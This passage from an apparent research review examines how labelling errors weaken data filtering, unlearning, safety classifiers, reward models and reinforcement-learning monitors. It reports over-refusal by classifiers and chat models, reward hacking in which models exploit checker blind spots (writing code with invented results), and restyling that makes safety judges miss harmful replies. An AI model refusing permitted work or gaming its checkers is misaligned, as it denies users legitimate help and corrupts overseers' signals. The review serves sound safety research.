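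Other evidence also suggests that large models can benefit from low-quality text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on raw web text and on versions with low-quality pages removed by standard filters. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did best with the raw text. Adding web pages with shuffled words hurt the smallest model but helped larger ones, apparently because the models could still learn which words occur together.

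Mohri and colleagues tested quality filters, not safety filters, so their results do not show that a large model would learn a dangerous skill from a few pages that a filter missed. But the results do make it risky to assume that fragments are harmless. They also suggest that the very low threshold could lose more useful text than Rathi and Radford's results indicate, because a developer who is running out of text would be discarding pages from which a large model could still learn something.

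The relearning tests give mixed evidence. Roland and colleagues trained their filtered models further on half a million tokens from each forget domain, and the larger models recovered a smaller part of what they had lost relative to an unfiltered model. In Glarou and Jaggi's table, larger models needed slightly less text to catch up after document filtering but more after token filtering, although the largest token-filtered model also had a stricter filter than the others. Part of what those models learned may have been the style of medical papers. Roland and colleagues reduced that effect by including ordinary scientific papers in the general training data.

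Current evidence suggests that filtering becomes more effective relative to an unfiltered model as models grow, at least up to a few billion parameters. Rathi and Radford's result is the most relevant to labelling errors, because their classifier was imperfect at every size and the slowdown still grew up to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues assumed accurate labels in their scaling test, so it provides little evidence about the effect of missed documents. The experiments with deliberately wrong or missing labels all used models with fewer than a billion parameters, far too small to show whether a frontier model could learn a dangerous skill from the few documents its filter missed.

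## Choosing what a model should unlearn

Filtering and gradient routing have to take place during training. Unlearning starts with a finished model, which the developer trains a little further on the forget set and usually also on a *retain set*, examples of what the model should keep. Most methods minimise a weighted sum:

total loss = forget loss + γ × retain loss

A larger γ protects the retain set more. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. *Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training, making the model worse at predicting the forget set. Its loss is unbounded, so the whole model can collapse. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) uses a bounded loss to reduce that risk, and RMU scrambles the model's internal activations.

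Someone or something has to write the forget set, though most research on unlearning takes it as given. Here, that writer is the labeller, and its misses are the things the model knows and should unlearn but the forget set leaves out.

### GPT-4's list of Harry Potter terms

In one of the first attempts to make a large language model forget something, GPT-4 did much of the choosing. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to remove the Harry Potter books from Llama 2 7B Chat. They rejected gradient ascent because most words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot. Penalising the model for completing "my name is" with "Harry" mostly damages its grasp of how people introduce themselves. They wanted the model to predict what a model that had never read the books would predict, and approximated this in three steps:

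1. GPT-4 read random passages and listed expressions peculiar to the books, each with a generic replacement. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". The combined list had about 1,500 terms.
2. The researchers made these replacements in the text and recorded what the original Llama predicted at each point.
3. They trained Llama to make the same predictions when it read the original text.

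After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" as the next word after "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22% to zero.

If GPT-4 had left "Muggle" off the list, the word would have stayed in the altered text with all its old associations, and step 3 would have trained Llama to keep them. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) describes this preservation of unlisted terms as a strength of the method, because it protects unrelated concepts that appear in the same documents, but it equally protects concepts that GPT-4 should have listed and missed.

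Eldan and Russinovich had a partial safeguard against omissions. They trained a second copy of Llama further on the books and lowered the score of every token that this copy favoured more strongly:

adjusted score = score on the altered text − 5 × max(0, second copy's score − score on the altered text)

This could suppress a term that GPT-4 had missed. But without the list, a similar correction failed even on basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are".

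### What later tests recovered

The model's familiarity with Harry Potter fell from 0.29 to 0.007 on Eldan and Russinovich's own measure, but they still found a few leaks. The model named Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools, and it was still familiar with the insult "Mudblood".

They suspected that the first leak came from a gap in the documents. Their forget set consisted of the books and synthetic discussions of them, but Llama had probably also read about the merchandise and the theme park. A term missing from GPT-4's list cannot explain this leak, because "Hogwarts" appears in the sample of the list that they printed.

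In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) tried ten prompts, including some with words he thought the list might have missed. Two answers named Harry Potter. One of them correctly explained "muggle", although it credited the series to Terry Pratchett. Ten prompts provide little more than anecdotal evidence, and Shostack concedes that "muggle" was probably on the list.

The more serious problem was that the model retained facts about Harry Potter after learning to avoid the vocabulary associated with them. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, point out that the familiarity score is higher for text containing Harry Potter terms, which the training suppressed. On trivia questions, the unlearned model did about as well as the original, and slightly better when it had to write short answers. Simple classifiers could also identify the correct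 answers to easy questions from its internal activations as accurately as from the original's. Further training on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the books, brought its familiarity score close to the original model's.

Evidence from other languages is mixed. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian easily drew out Harry Potter facts after unlearning. Lynch and colleagues found that the unlearned model remained less familiar with the books than the original model in both Spanish and Russian. However, the original model did so poorly in those languages that the comparison is weak.

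GPT-4 had also helped write the 300 test prompts and grade the answers while the researchers tuned the method. The researchers checked the final answers by hand because GPT-4's grading was inaccurate. Still, if GPT-4 missed the same things when writing the prompts as when writing the list, the prompts were unlikely to reveal them. Similarly, when developers used Perspective for both filtering and evaluation, the evaluation could not reveal Perspective's own errors.

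The method also removed too much. Scores on general benchmarks fell by at most about 2.6 percentage points, but Lynch and colleagues tested subjects closer to the books and found significant losses on English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films.

### Losing words and losing facts

A forget set may contain the right documents, but with degraded text. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately degraded a forget set. They used RMU to remove weapons-related biology from Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and tested it on the biology questions from WMDP. In some runs they masked random tokens. In others a language model rewrote the text, sometimes adding a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies machine-written text. KGW and SynthID are two watermarking methods.

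| Forget set | WMDP biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| Original text | 32.3% | 56.9% |
| 30% of tokens masked | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| Rewritten | 31.4% | 56.8% |
| Rewritten, SynthID watermark | 32.2% | 56.8% |
| Rewritten, weak KGW watermark | 31.3% | 56.9% |
| Rewritten, strong KGW watermark | 37.6% | 54.6% |

Random guessing scores about 25%. Unlearning worked almost as well with 30% of the tokens masked as with the full text, but became clearly less effective when more were masked. The strong KGW watermark did more harm because it ruined the text. One sample begins, "Peptids is like very important for signal thing."

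Wang and colleagues think unlearning still worked on masked and rewritten text because the important words were mostly still there. They had a language model pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity and found that 89% remained after masking and 94.5% after rewriting. Unlearning on those words alone worked about as well as using the full text.

The 89% is higher than expected, since masking 30% of tokens at random should leave only about 70% of the important ones. The reason may be that a term counts as surviving if any of its mentions does, in which case a term with two mentions would survive 1 − 0.3² = 91% of the time. Repetition would also explain why moderate masking does so little harm. If a text states a fact three times, masking 30% of the statements removes all three only 2.7% of the time, but masking 70% removes all three 34% of the time.

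Leaving a fact out altogether removes every mention of it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested this with TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors do not exist, the researchers could control exactly what Llama 2 7B Chat knew about them. They chose 20 authors and split 15 facts about each into three groups of five:

- The model had learned five facts, and the forget set included them.
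- It had learned another five, but the forget set omitted them.
- It had never learned the last five, although a user might still ask the developer to remove them.

They then unlearned by gradient ascent, once with only the first group in the forget set and once with the never-learned facts added. The table shows the average probability the model assigned to the words of the correct answers.

| Facts tested | Before unlearning | Learned facts in the forget set | Never-learned facts added |
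|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but omitted | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

In the run without never-learned facts, almost none of the targeted forgetting spread from an author's listed facts to the omitted ones. The probability for omitted facts fell to 0.624, but the probability for facts about unrelated authors fell almost as far, to 0.658, because the model had become worse overall.

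Kim and colleagues explain this with gradients. After one small step of size η on a forget set F, the loss on any other set D changes by approximately

change in loss on D ≈ η × (gradient of F · gradient of D)

The dot product is large if the two sets depend on the same parameters in the same way. For the omitted facts, it was about the same as for facts about other authors.

Masking and omission therefore have very different effects in these two studies, as the repetition argument predicts. But that argument cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a small subset of a forget set worked as well as all of it, even though whole examples were dropped. The effect of omission seems to depend on whether the remaining examples can stand in for the missing ones. Papers on weapons-related biology share a vocabulary and a subject, so scrambling the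 model's activations on some of them probably affects the others. An invented author's birthplace, by contrast, is unrelated to her father's profession.

The methods also differed. RMU acts on internal activations, while gradient ascent acts on particular answers. Neither study ran a decisive test, which would use one method and one forget set, and remove the same amount of text as scattered words in one run and as whole facts in another.

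### Asking the model what it knows

Adding never-learned facts to the forget set barely improved forgetting, but it lowered the average probability for facts about other authors from 0.658 to 0.412. Gradient ascent on a known fact mostly changes parameters specific to that fact. An unknown fact has no such parameters, so gradient ascent changes ones that the model uses for many other things. Gradient ascent without a retain loss is crude, and a better method would probably limit the damage.

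Such mistakes are likely in practice, because a person who asks a company to delete their data cannot see which details the model memorised. Kim and colleagues therefore extract these details from the model itself. They prompt it five times to recall everything it can about a person, and use GPT-4o to split the answers into single facts. They then ask follow-up questions, for example about the publication year of a book in its answers. Finally, they ask a question about each fact five times and drop the facts on which the model's answers contradict each other too often.

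The next table compares this with two simpler ways of generating a forget set, using the 20 authors' original questions and answers as the standard. The last column shows how much one unlearning step raised the loss on facts about other authors from its starting value of 0.45.

| How the forget set was made | Share of original facts found | Share of listed facts not in the original data | Rise in loss |
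|---|---|---|---|
| A language model freely recalls questions and answers | 18% | 91% | 3.53 |
| The procedure from RWKU, an earlier benchmark | 16% | 68% | 0.31 |
| Kim and colleagues' procedure | 38% | 54% | 0.11 |

The model lost more unrelated knowledge when a larger share of the forget set was material it had never been taught. Checking for consistent answers cut Kim and colleagues' list from 757 items to 300 and raised its precision from 23% to 43% without lowering recall.

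A recall of 38% is still low for a request to delete someone's data. The scoring was strict, and for more than half of the missed items, at least part of the answer was on the list. But the list includes only what the questions bring out, so if the model outputs a fact only in response to an unusual prompt, this procedure will probably miss it and the fact will stay in the model.

### Choosing words and internal features

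Even a well-chosen passage consists mostly of ordinary words. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of selecting the words that carry the unwanted information, so that only those words are unlearned. The first prompts GPT-4o to pick out the words that answer each question. The second uses DistilBERT, a much smaller model, to guess each word from the rest of the passage, and counts every word it guesses wrongly as unwanted.

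The table gives results for Llama 2 7B with GPT-4o as the selector and 5% of TOFU's fictitious authors as the target. Utility measures retained ability, and the original model scores 0.76. Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the model with one never trained on those authors. A value near 1 means the test detects almost no difference between them.

| Method | Utility, all words | Utility, selected words | Forget quality, all words | Forget quality, selected words |
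|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | – | 0.67 | – | 0.96 |

Unlearning only selected words preserved more of the model's ability with every method, but the model still lost most of its utility under NPO. Zhou and colleagues found that the model was forgetting the ordinary words too, although the forget loss did not target them. Their own method therefore also trains the model to keep predicting those words, and it directly lowers the scores of unwanted words.

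Selection did not always improve forgetting either. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, it reduced NPO's forget quality from 0.63 to 0.02. A word that the selector wrongly leaves out is not unlearned, and Zhou and colleagues' method even trains the model to retain it.

DistilBERT's rule predictably misclassifies private details that are easy to guess, such as a French author's birth in Paris, as ordinary, and harmless but surprising words as unwanted. GPT-4o generally gave better results, but its selections varied. Across three runs with the same instructions, any two selections shared 87% to 91% of the words found in either. Zhou and colleagues also doubt that word selection suits weapons-related knowledge, which is spread across whole texts.

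A developer could go further and switch off features inside the model. Language models could select them from written descriptions, as they selected the medical features for Rathi and Radford's token filter. Rathi and Radford used those features only to label text, and a later classifier could average out some mistakes. If a developer deleted the chosen features directly, errors in the descriptions would immediately affect the model. Deleting a feature described as medical that also responds to ordinary biology would remove some of the model's knowledge of biology, and excluding poorly described features from the selection would leave any medical ones among them in place.

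### When developers find only some of the bad data

Developers also use unlearning to repair a model after discovering that some of its training data was wrong or manipulated, but they rarely find all the bad data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, named this problem *corrective unlearning* and studied it in image classifiers by corrupting the training data in two ways. They added a small white patch to the corner of some images, which taught the model to assign any image with that patch to the same wrong class. Separately, they swapped the labels of half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs.

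Unlearning methods usually try to match the result of retraining from scratch without the forget set. Here, retraining itself failed when manipulated data made up 1% of the training set and only 80% of it was found and deleted, because the retrained model learned the same fault from the remaining 20%.

One method, selective synaptic dampening, weakens the parameters that are unusually important for the forget set. It removed the effect of the white patch when developers had found only 10% of the manipulated images. But it noticeably lowered the model's overall accuracy, and it failed completely on the swapped labels.

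*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer et al., 2025) explains much of this pattern by how similar the bad examples are to one another. Images with the same white patch are very similar in this sense, and randomly mislabelled images are not. Similarity helps a method that works from the known examples, because a shared pattern probably depends on a small set of parameters. But it hurts a method that also trains on the rest of the data, because a few missed examples are enough to teach the model the pattern again. A missed random error, by contrast, mostly affects the model's answer for that one image.

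Many unlearning methods for language models also train on a retain set, so a developer should check that set for missed target material as well. Schoepf and colleagues' method is designed for such misses. It adds new neurons to the trained network, directs what the network learns from the missed examples into those neurons, and then removes or deactivates them, much as gradient routing does during pretraining. In tests on small image classifiers, it was the only method that did well with every kind of fault, even when developers had found as little as 10% of the bad data.

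Goel and colleagues' results may be optimistic for a developer who relies on a labeller. They assumed that the known examples were a random sample of the bad data, as they would be if someone had carefully checked randomly chosen items. A labeller that consistently misses some kinds of bad data finds a biased sample, and the missed examples may share a pattern that none of the known ones contain.

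## Harmfulness labels written by language models

Filtering and unlearning mostly target a model's knowledge. Developers also want a chat model to refuse harmful requests, and some add a separate classifier that stops a harmful conversation if the model doesn't. Training the chat model to refuse and training the classifier both require many thousands of conversations labelled harmful or harmless. A language model can supply those labels by following a written list of rules, called a *constitution*. Where the rules leave a question open, the labels depend on the language model's own tendencies, which often resolve it the same way in thousands of examples.

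### From a list of rules to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained two classifiers to stop conversations about chemical weapons. One checks what the user writes and the other what the model replies. Such classifiers mainly guard a finished model, though Chen and colleagues used one to filter pretraining data. The training has six steps:

1. Researchers write two lists. One names harmful subjects, such as obtaining or producing certain controlled chemicals. The other names harmless subjects, such as school chemistry and common medicines.
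2. A language model without any training to refuse writes requests on the listed subjects, then harmful and harmless replies. The label follows from what the researchers asked it to write, so nobody has to read each example.
3. Another language model removes accidental refusals, which could otherwise enter the data as examples of harmful replies.
4. Programs paraphrase the examples and translate them into other languages.
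5. The researchers train a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on all of this plus ordinary harmless conversations.
6. They set a limit on false positives, then choose the thresholds that catch the most harmful conversations within it.

Step 4 copies any wrong label from step 2 to every paraphrase and translation. Wrong labels are likely where the two lists overlap. The harmful list includes information on how to access chemical laboratories, and the harmless list includes "accessing a college laboratory". A student's question about getting into the university's chemistry laboratory fits both, so its label depends on which list the language model was using.

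Gaps in the harmless list made the classifiers worse at catching harmful conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that including examples based on this list improved detection by over 40%. The limit in step 6 is probably the reason. If a classifier gives high scores to chemistry homework, the researchers have to raise the threshold to stay within the limit, which lets more harmful conversations through.

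The harmless list includes crimes such as phishing and counterfeiting because this classifier is only supposed to stop chemical weapons. Leaving out any one of three groups of examples made the classifiers worse: these crimes, harmless chemistry, or harmless everyday subjects.

A classifier can also inherit a definition of harm from the model it is trained from. Sharma and colleagues got the best results from a version of Haiku that had only been pretrained. A version already trained to be harmless did worse, probably because that training had taught it a broader idea of harm. For example, it might treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, when the constitution covers only those used in chemical weapons.

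A label can also be right for a whole conversation but wrong for most of its words. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, wanted a classifier that could stop a reply while the model was still writing it, but each of their training conversations had only one label. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the classifier towards a 50% probability of harm on that paragraph. They therefore gave the tokens in a conversation different weights. If zₜ is the classifier's score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, the weight is

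wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the conversation. A token with a score of −3 counts about 1/400 as much as one with a score of 3, so the harmless opening of a harmful conversation hardly affects training. In a harmless conversation, the formula puts most of the weight on the strongest false alarm.

This classifier was a *probe*, a simple calculation on the chat model's internal activations. It learned from the scores of another constitutional classifier, which had itself learned from synthetic examples. Training the probe on the original labels instead worked about as well, so the extra step did little harm. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. But it made different mistakes from them, and combining it with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone.

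### The nuclear classifier on real traffic

Anthropic's classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons shows how far a synthetic test can differ from real use. The US National Nuclear Security Administration supplied a list of indicators for telling worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Because the agency had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect user data, they tested the classifier on hundreds of synthetic exchanges. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% correctly overall.

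These figures also reveal what the test contained. Since every error was a miss,

harmful share of the test = (100 − 96.2) / (100 − 94.8) = 3.8 / 5.2 = 0.73

Only about 27% of the exchanges were harmless. If there were 300 exchanges, about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless conversations would have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Harmful conversations are far rarer in real traffic than in the test, so wrongly flagging even 0.1% of harmless conversations could make most flags wrong.

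Anthropic then ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, where it did produce false positives. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Such conversations fall in a grey area between weapons development and the harmless subjects on the agency's list, and Anthropic acknowledges that synthetic data rarely captures such cases. The false positive rate can therefore rise when the news changes what people talk about, even if the classifier doesn't change.

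In a later step, a program summarises several flagged conversations together, and it correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged test prompts from Anthropic employees who didn't know it was running, but they had deliberately made those prompts concerning. Anthropic says the classifier works well on real conversations but gives no error rates for them.

### Training a chat model on another model's verdicts

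With AI feedback, the labels shape the chat model itself. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this method, developed at Anthropic. The researchers first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful replies, and trained a chat model on the rewrites. The chat model wrote two replies to each of 182,831 prompts intended to provoke harmful answers. A second language model received each pair with one of 16 written principles, chosen at random, and estimated the probability that each reply was the less harmful one.

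These comparisons, along with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model to score replies. Reinforcement learning then trained the chat model to write replies that scored highly. A flaw in a principle could therefore affect the comparisons, then the reward model's scores, and then the chat model's behaviour.

Bai and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained the chat model too much. It became overly harsh in response to harmful prompts, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They rewrote some principles to discourage overreactions and accusations. The replies seemed to improve, but the researchers didn't measure by how much.

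Using 16 principles also made the reward model more robust than using a single one. An oddly worded principle affects only about a sixteenth of the labels, and the other principles may offset its effect.

When the labelling model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and the chat model learned to give more extreme replies. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so that a nearly certain verdict counted as only a slight preference. This reduced the influence of overconfident mistakes, but also of verdicts whose confidence was justified.

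### Verdicts that change with dialect and style

A labeller should give the same verdict on two texts with the same meaning. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 17 reward models. The study used rules to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, from White-aligned English into African American English. All 17 models then picked the better reply less often, by 4 percentage points on average and by up to 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

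Some of the changed verdicts concerned safety, and they included both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusal. When a user asked for their partner's phone PIN in White-aligned English, one reward model correctly favoured the refusal, but in African American English it favoured a reply that gave the number. Another model correctly favoured a sympathetic answer to someone asking where to have a sick dog put down, but favoured a refusal when the replies were in African American English.

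The reward models also generally gave higher scores to replies in White-aligned English, even when the prompt was in African American English. Training on such scores would teach a chat model to avoid African American English, although Mire and colleagues didn't train one to check. Their translations may contain errors or sound unnatural. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six models favoured White-aligned English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no significant preference. Those texts were mostly social media posts without a prompt, whereas reward models normally score replies to prompts.

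Style has a large effect on safety judges, the language models and classifiers that decide whether a reply is harmful. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite replies in other styles, and the changes hardly affected how people judged them. Retelling the replies as stories made three judges miss more of the harmful ones, by 24, 20 and 12 percentage points. It instead made Llama Guard wrongly flag more of the harmless ones, by 6 points. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy.

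*Style Over Substance* (2026) found that adding a single sentence to replies changed 8% to 20% of the verdicts of some judges, including a safety classifier already in use. The styles that affected verdicts differed from judge to judge. The paper recommends that researchers restyle the replies, score them again and publish the share of verdicts that change.

Apologies seem to influence language model judges especially strongly. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found apologetic wording could shift judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. A chat model trained on such verdicts could get a higher score by adding an apology without changing the rest of its reply.

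The accuracy of these labels also depends on the subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found language models unreliable at spotting unsafe financial advice but better at recognising violence. The language of a reply could affect how consistent the models' judgments were, and different models often disagreed about the same reply.

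The choice of judge can also determine whether misses or false positives are more common. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well models respect human rights, compared several judges with human labels and found fairly high agreement overall. But Grok, Gemini and Fanar, a model from Qatar, all had more missed violations than false positives. Fanar's ratio of misses to false positives was between 14 and 20 to one without examples in the prompt and about five to one with them. Another model had more false positives than misses. One judge's built-in safety filter often blocked it from judging violations, so the worst replies were the most likely to go unlabeled.

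### Refusals of harmless requests

When a labeller wrongly flags harmless conversations, users get refusals. Sharma and colleagues measured how often their classifiers blocked different kinds of text. The first row shows a prototype, which covered more kinds of weapon than the later version in the other rows. The later version also had a longer list of harmless subjects.

| Text | Share that the classifiers blocked |
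|---|---|
| All Claude.ai traffic, prototype | about 44% |
| All Claude.ai traffic, later version | 0.38% |
| Users' chemistry questions | 3.4% |
| Chemistry exam questions from MMLU | 1.5% |
| Graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA | 26% |

The chat model itself refused another 3.6% of the users' chemistry questions, so the classifiers almost doubled the number of refusals. Among classifiers that caught the same share of harmful conversations, larger ones generally made fewer mistakes on the exam questions. Sharma and colleagues therefore suspect that Haiku didn't understand the hardest chemistry well enough.

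Cunningham and colleagues' system would have refused 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025. They compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but much of the difference probably comes from stricter limits on false positives. With those limits, their version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

A low overall refusal rate can also hide a high rate for one group. If one conversation in 1,000 were about graduate-level chemistry, a classifier could refuse 26% of those conversations and add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate. Chemists would often run into refusals that the average user would hardly notice.

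Developers can correct such a classifier by moving its threshold, but a chat model that has learned to refuse from its training labels is harder to correct. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) traced learned refusals to Helpful and Harmless, a widely used Anthropic dataset in which people compared pairs of replies. They took three older models with no previous safety training and trained them on the helpfulness comparisons alone, on the full dataset, and on a version that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim".

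| Model | Safe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Safe prompts refused, full data | Safe prompts refused, no identity terms | Unsafe prompts refused, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 34% | 23% | 61% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16% | 17% | 44% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26% | 21% | 63% |

The harmlessness comparisons taught the models to refuse many unsafe prompts, but also many safe ones. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% of those with the word "older" and 30% of those with "young". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness data, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness data. The models had apparently learned to treat some groups' names as signs of harm, as toxicity classifiers did with the word "gay".

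Chehbouni and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they may also have counted replies in which a model said it didn't understand the question. Current chat models are far more capable than these three and may refuse at very different rates.

### Comparison with human labels

Replacing language models with people would not remove these errors. People made the comparisons in the Helpful and Harmless dataset, and Anthropic hadn't told them what counted as harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the replies that had won a harmlessness comparison:

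- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model refused or explained why the request was harmful.
- 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to give a useful answer.
- 43.7% were harmful but had beaten something worse.

A comparison between two replies can be correct even if both are bad. But Chehbouni and colleagues first trained their models to imitate the winning replies, a common first step, so the models learned directly from the bad replies that had won.

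The instructions caused some of these problems. Bai and colleagues explain that Anthropic had asked its workers to judge only harm, so the workers could easily prefer an evasive answer such as "I can't answer that". The reward model then learned to reward evasion, and the chat model became evasive. A gap in the instructions can therefore cause systematic errors in human labels too.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, searched for wrong labels in 11 safety datasets, most of which people had labelled. They compared each text's label with those of the texts most similar to it in meaning and changed the labels that fitted worst. They changed an average of 6.16% of the labels in each dataset, with a high of 15.1% in Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. Some of the errors in that dataset arose because Zhu and colleagues, when preparing the data, had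 labelled one reply in each pair harmless even if both were harmful.

They then trained small classifiers on the original and the changed labels. The table gives F1 scores for the comments and accuracy for the conversations, as percentages. The tests used only examples whose label had stayed the same, except in the second row.

| Test | BERT, original labels | BERT, changed labels | GPT-2, original labels | GPT-2, changed labels |
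|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 72.5 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 73.7 |
| Toxic comments, rechecked by people | 47.3 | 53.9 | 41.3 | 55.2 |
| Threatening comments | 37.6 | 51.0 | 31.3 | 49.0 |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data | 48.0 | 63.2 | 52.2 | 61.5 |

The changed labels helped in every row, but many of the changes were probably wrong. When people rechecked 1,000 of the changed toxicity labels, they agreed with only 415. Nearly all the changes they rejected were from harmless to toxic. F1 doesn't include harmless comments that a classifier correctly passes, so the classifiers' scores may have risen partly because they flagged more comments.

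The same people also disagreed with 189 of 1,000 labels that the method had left alone. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it found 415 of 604 errors, or 69%. But the two samples were the same size, although the method had changed only 4.82% of the toxicity labels. Weighting each sample by its real share gives

errors found = 4.82% × 0.415 = 2.0% of all labels
errors missed = 95.18% × 0.189 = 18.0% of all labels

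By this measure, the method found only a tenth of the errors, and about 20% of the original labels were wrong. Many of these errors may be differences of opinion. The dataset counted a comment as toxic if 30% of its annotators did, so a new annotator could reasonably disagree with the label.

Getting several opinions on every item is expensive. Zhu and colleagues estimate that ten opinions on each of two million comments in seven categories would cost roughly two million dollars at the 1.5 cents Jigsaw paid per judgement.

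A language model can help find mistakes in human labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), experts rechecked items on which language models disagreed with the original labels, and found many errors in those labels. The datasets were about whether a text agrees with its source, not about safety. This method also can't find errors that the people and the language models share.

Bai and colleagues compared human and AI labels more directly. On 438 questions about which of two replies was better, their largest language models did nearly as well as a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons. Crowdworkers also judged the chat model trained with AI feedback less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. This second comparison is biased towards AI feedback, because the human labels came from the period when evasive answers could win, but the crowdworkers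 in the final test were told to prefer replies that explained their objections.

The human labels were therefore out of date, and replacing them would have meant paying people to compare the replies again. With AI feedback, Bai and colleagues could rewrite a principle and have a language model redo the comparisons. Sharma and colleagues found in early tests that they could similarly reduce a classifier's false positives by adding the subjects it wrongly blocked to the harmless list and retraining it, but they first had to notice which subjects those were.

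## Monitors that label behaviour during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a labeller's mistakes can spread, because its verdicts influence what the model writes next.

Many developers now use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model responds to the same prompt several times, a labeller gives each response a reward r, and training makes the responses that beat the group's average more likely:

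advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model tries a hard problem 16 times. Fifteen attempts earn 0, and one wrong answer earns 1 because the labeller accepts it by mistake. That answer gets an advantage of 3.9, and each of the others gets −0.26. If the model can repeat whatever earned the reward, the next group of attempts may contain two or three such answers, and later groups more. Training therefore works as a search for outputs that the labeller accepts, and even a narrow class of errors that the labeller misses can become the model's usual behaviour.

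### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The clearest evidence comes from tasks where a program or a second model checks whether an answer is correct. A checker that accepts a wrong answer makes the same kind of mistake as a monitor that misses cheating, because both let training reward something it shouldn't. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that their structure matters more than their rate.

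Random errors mostly slow training down. If a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, a correct answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

Training favours correct answers as long as J is above zero. One experiment in the review flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which reduces J to 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.8% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. However, training can fail even when J is positive. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with rewards flipped on only 30% of questions, although J was 0.4.

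Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors. They trained two small language models on long decimal sums, using a checker that had the right answers but made mistakes the researchers had designed. Moderate random errors delayed learning without much effect on the final result. Rejecting every correct answer in a certain format also only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format.

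Systematic wrong acceptances did lasting damage. In one version, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi give these final results:

| Word that the checker always accepted | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| "python" | 0.6% |

When the trigger was "Certainly", the model added the word and mostly kept calculating properly, but it stopped improving once wrong answers received as much reward as right ones. When the trigger was "python", the model began writing code with invented results and lost the ability to do the sums. It did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the reward was too small.

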